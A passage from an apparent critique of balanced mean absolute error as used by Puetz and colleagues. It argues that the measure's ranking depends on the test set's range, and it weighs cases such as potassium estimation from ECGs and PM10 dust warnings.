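The example $Y=X+\varepsilon$ shows how much a comparison can depend on the test set. The honest forecast $X$ has an ordinary MAE of 0.80, and the exaggerated forecast $2X$ has 1.13. Balanced MAE, with equal weight on all outcomes in a chosen range, is also lower for $X$ when the range is −3 to 3 (0.92 against 1.13), but it is higher for $X$ when the range is −5 to 5 (1.35 against 1.13). Puetz and colleagues set the range from the lowest to the highest target in the test set. That range would typically be about −3.5 to 3.5 with a hundred test cases and −5.5 to 5.5 with ten thousand, so collecting more test data could change which forecast has the lower error.

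The objection is weak when the inputs almost determine the target, as they do for atomic forces or battery charge. For battery charge, however, the plain model was already nearly as accurate at rare values as at common ones, and no remedy improved on it by more than about 2 percent.

Balanced scoring is also right when values that are rare in the training data will be common in use. For example, a hospital might use the potassium model only on patients whom doctors suspect of having an abnormal level. If abnormal and normal levels are about equally frequent among these patients, and if patients with a given level have the same kind of ECG as in the training data, the balanced score estimates the error that the hospital will see. Balanced scoring also suits users who have a duty to be equally accurate for everyone, however rare their values, and who can accept a higher average error as a result.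 A maker of medical devices might have this duty to patients with unusual values.

Dust warnings are a harder case. Puetz and colleagues justify balanced scoring on PM10 partly because extreme concentrations trigger health advisories and traffic restrictions. But a city that issues warnings will see many clean days for each severe episode, and its sensor readings of severe values are uncertain. A model tuned to balanced MAE would overestimate the dust on many ordinary days to come closer on the few severe ones, and the score would not count the false alarms as such. As with record weather, a predicted probability of exceeding the limit, scored on all days, would serve the city better. The city could then choose the probability at which it acts by weighing the harm of a needless traffic ban against that of a missed one.
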